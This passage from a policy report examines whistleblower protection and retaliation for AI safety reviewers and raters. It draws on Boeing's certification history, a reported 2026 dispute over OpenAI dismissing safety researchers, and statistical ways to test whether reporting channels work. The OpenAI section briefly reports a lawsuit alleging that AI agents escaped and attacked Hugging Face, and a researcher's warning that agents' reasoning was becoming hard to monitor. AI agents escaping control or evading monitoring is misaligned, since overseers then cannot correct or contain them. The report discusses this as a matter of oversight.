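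Companies' own records show far less retaliation. JD Supra's *Signals Show Heightened Stress on Workplace Cultures* reports that complaints of retaliation made up 3.08% of reports at the median organisation in 2024, and that investigators upheld only 18% of those complaints. Most people who believe they have suffered retaliation evidently don't return to the channel to say so, which is understandable if they blame the channel. A supplier therefore can't rely on complaints to find retaliation, and has to contact the people who made reports.

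In earlier research, the Ethics & Compliance Initiative found that the first acts of retaliation came within three weeks of a report and that further acts generally continued for a year or more. A check for retaliation that waits until the investigation has closed may come too late to stop it. A supplier could phone a rater who has made a report in the third week, while the case is still open, and look at her hours again after 12 months.

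### Boeing's in-house certifiers

Aircraft certification offers the closest precedent for reviewers who work inside the company they judge. The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve designs and aircraft on its behalf, and it relies on their signatures even though Boeing pays them. A developer's safety staff are in much the same position if their tests support claims the developer makes to a government. Embedded evaluators are more independent because they work for another employer, but they also work every day among people who want to ship the product.

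In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the certifying employees who answered said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it, according to a US House committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX. Boeing had these results two years before the first of the two MAX crashes. The survey shows that people with formal authority to refuse a signature did not always feel free to use it, but it does not show that pressure caused the design faults.

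Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It forbids supervisors at makers of large airliners from interfering with employees who certify on the FAA's behalf, and allows civil penalties for violations. Interference includes harassment and threats meant to influence a decision, and assigning duties that conflict with certification work. The law also requires the FAA to approve the people a company picks for the role, and lets them talk to the FAA without going through their managers.

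In 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 of Boeing's certifying employees, and about a third described problems such as pressure or obstacles to their independence. Comparing this with the 39% in 2016 can't establish whether the pressure had eased, because the questions differed and, with only 32 people interviewed, the true share in 2021 could have been anywhere from about a fifth to a half.

The Act also set up a panel of outside experts, which reported in February 2024 after more than 250 interviews. It found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its certifying employees, which left fewer opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions. The panel also found a gap between what senior managers said about safety culture and what other employees experienced, and some employees doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them.

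In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for a series of violations. According to the FAA, a Boeing employee had pressed one of the certifiers to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the certifier had decided that the aircraft did not comply. This happened between September 2023 and February 2024, about three years after the law passed. The case shows that an outside authority could establish the facts and try to punish the company, though a single case can't show how common such pressure still was.

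AI reviewers have no equivalent of the FAA to call, but a developer could still copy the more practical parts of the arrangement. It could ban product-side managers from influencing a safety reviewer's pay, bonus or place on a redundancy list, and name an outsider whom reviewers may contact without permission. Those managers should also have no influence over whether an embedded evaluator's contract is renewed.

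### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, whose report revealed the scale of the attack. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. More than a thousand staff at AI companies took up the term in an open letter in July.

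Nobody disputes those facts, or that all three had raised concerns. The dispute is about why OpenAI dismissed them.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that the company suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denied doing. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had cited the way he communicated with METR, without saying which messages it meant or putting anything in writing. The Indian Express (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

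Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her over access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers said in their joint letter that she had opened a sensitive email by accident and told an executive about it. They also said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and were not the source of a recent press leak about the company's models.

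OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a public statement on 9 October, it said it had also found a significant breach of trust that the researchers had not mentioned in their letter. It did not describe the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising concerns and praised the researchers' willingness to speak up. METR declined to comment.

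The public therefore has detailed accounts from the researchers, a general one from OpenAI, and no documents that would settle the matter. The lack of detail does not prove that OpenAI had a bad reason, since employers often withhold details to protect other people's privacy or because they expect a lawsuit. But OpenAI could easily have told each researcher in writing which action broke which rule, and if Korbak's account is accurate, it did not do so.

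Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. All three dismissed researchers had publicly expressed alarm about AI while they worked there. Mowshowitz, who sympathises with them, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Speaking out alone therefore doesn't explain the timing of the dismissals. But all three had close links to OpenAI's most embarrassing safety incident, OpenAI dismissed them within weeks of METR's report on it, and two of them say that contact with evaluators was the stated reason. If an evaluator's main contact can lose his job over undefined mistakes in talking to evaluators, his successor will probably tell them less.

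Both explanations could be partly true. An employee who breaks a confidentiality rule may keep her job if her managers like her. Under California's general whistleblower law, an employee must show that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated people who mishandled similar information but had not raised concerns. The researchers would also have to show that their reports qualified for protection, which would be harder for anything they told only to METR.

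No court, regulator or independent investigator appears to have published a finding on the dismissals, and the three do not appear to have sued. In November California sued OpenAI over the safety of its testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The state is suing for public nuisance and unfair business practices, not retaliation. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). A trial may reveal whether employees had reported those signs and what happened to their reports.

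The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but OpenAI included METR among the evaluators it admitted in November. The researchers had also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. The November programme does this only in part, through lists of approved contacts that may make staff more cautious.

People have made similar accusations against OpenAI before. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024 for alleged leaks. Mowshowitz recalls that Aschenbrenner considered the leak a pretext and said he was fired for taking security concerns to the board. Repeated disputes like this make staff more suspicious, but a company with many secrets and outspoken researchers would probably have several even if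 it treated everyone fairly.

The researchers warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI could test this by comparing how many safety concerns its staff raised each month, and how many employees spoke to outside evaluators, before and after the dismissals. A sharp fall in both would support the warning. If OpenAI published the figures, evaluators could check the number of employees who spoke to them against their own records.

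### Measuring a channel's performance

A company with a well-written policy may have a channel that nobody trusts. ASIC (2025), Australia's corporate regulator, reviewed companies' whistleblowing programmes and found that 58% had not asked employees for feedback on them in the previous year. In 14%, nobody was responsible for protecting people who reported.

The total number of reports can hide a group that never uses the channel. Suppose an AI developer has 40 employees and 160 contract reviewers, and gets three reports in a year, all from employees. If each person were equally likely to report, all three reports would come from employees less than 1% of the time. The contract reviewers may not know that the channel is open to them, or they may fear losing their next assignment. The developer should count reports separately for employees, supplier staff, freelancers and outside evaluators.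 In a very small group, though, even the count could reveal who reported.

Time to feedback should be measured up to the point when a reviewer hears what someone has found or done, not when she receives an automatic acknowledgement. Cases that are still open have no closing date and so are left out of the average. A supplier that settles nine easy complaints in seven days each and leaves one about a senior manager open for a year can claim an average of seven days. It should publish the number and age of its open cases alongside the average. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) found that the median case took longer to resolve in 2025 and attributes this partly to more complex investigations, although understaffed investigation teams would have the same effect.

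There is no ideal share of reports for investigators to uphold, and ASIC found large differences in this share between companies. A very high share may mean that only people with solid proof dare to report, while a very low one may mean that reviewers misunderstand the rules or that investigators take the manager's word. A developer could have an outsider reread a random sample of rejected reports each year without seeing the original decision. If the outsider would have upheld many of them, the investigators are probably too strict.

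The most direct way to measure retaliation is to track people's careers after they report. Suppose a quarter of raters normally leave a supplier within a year. Of 30 raters who made named reports, about seven or eight would then leave even without retaliation. Twelve or more would leave by chance about one time in 20, so a number that high would need an explanation. Raters who reported should be compared with others who have similar projects and length of service, because people on a failing project are more likely both to complain and to lose their jobs.

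At typical reporting rates, a supplier with 200 raters would need about nine years to collect 30 reports. Several suppliers could instead send coded records to an outside researcher, who would combine them. The combined records would still leave out anonymous reporters, who may have the most to fear.

None of these measures include problems that were never reported through the channel. Each time a developer learns of a serious fault through an audit, a news story or some other route, it could ask reviewers whether they already knew about it. If they had known about eight of ten such faults and reported one, the channel is missing most of the problems it is meant to catch. Reviewers would need a promise that nobody would punish them for having kept quiet, or they would deny having known.

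### When nobody reports anything

ASIC found that companies with better-developed programmes generally received more reports. A company can receive none because it hasn't told anyone that the channel exists. Yet NAVEX (2018) quotes a finding, from conversations with compliance officers, that many leadership teams had a stated "goal" of zero reports.

The median in NAVEX's latest figures was 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025. At that rate, a supplier with 200 reviewers would expect 3.3 reports a year. If reports arrive independently, the chance of getting none in a year is e^(−3.3), or about 4%. A year with no reports would then be quite strong evidence that something was wrong.

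That benchmark may not suit the supplier, though. NAVEX (2025) gave a rate of only 0.67 reports per 100 people for organisations based in Europe in 2024. At that rate the supplier would expect 1.3 reports and would have about a 26% chance of receiving none. Morrison (2026) also notes in *Benchmarking* that the figures cover only organisations that received ten or more reports. A company with 200 employees would need five reports per 100 people to be included, so the benchmark is of little use for companies of that size.

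Assuming that reports are independent and that raters work full-time also makes a year without reports look more suspicious than it is. Reports often come in groups because several people complain about the same manager. If every problem produced three reports, the supplier would expect 1.1 problems a year and would receive no reports in about one year out of three. Many raters work part-time. If 200 raters each work ten hours a week, they work as many hours as about 50 full-time employees and have fewer chances to see anything wrong. At the 1.65 rate, the chance of a year without reports then rises to about 44%.

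How strongly silence suggests a bad channel also depends on how common bad channels are. Suppose one supplier in five has a channel that nobody trusts enough to use. After a silent year, the chance that a given supplier has such a channel is about 87% if the American-dominated benchmark applies, but only about 49% if the European one does. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a client should ask questions after a silent year rather than congratulate or accuse the supplier. A second silent year would be more worrying, because even at the European rate a trusted channel would go two years without a report only about 7% of the time.

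The cheapest next step is an anonymous survey by someone outside the supplier. It could ask raters whether they know how to report a problem, whether they saw one in the past year, and what they did about it. If 30 of the 200 saw a manager press someone to change a score and none of them used the channel, the supplier would know that problems are going unreported. The survey should also ask why they kept quiet, because better publicity won't help people who fear being identified. In a follow-up to its global survey, the Ethics & Compliance Initiative found that 19% of respondents feared being labeled a snitch, according to VCU's *"Snitches Get Stitches," and Other Barriers to Speak-up Culture* (2024).

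The supplier can also test the channel itself. An outsider could send a few invented reports in each of the raters' languages and record how long a useful reply takes. To test whether raters speak up, the supplier could put an obviously wrong scoring rule into a practice batch whose scores nobody will use, and count how many raters question it. It should tell the raters about the test afterwards and never use the results to grade anyone, because raters would trust the channel less if a trick lost them work.
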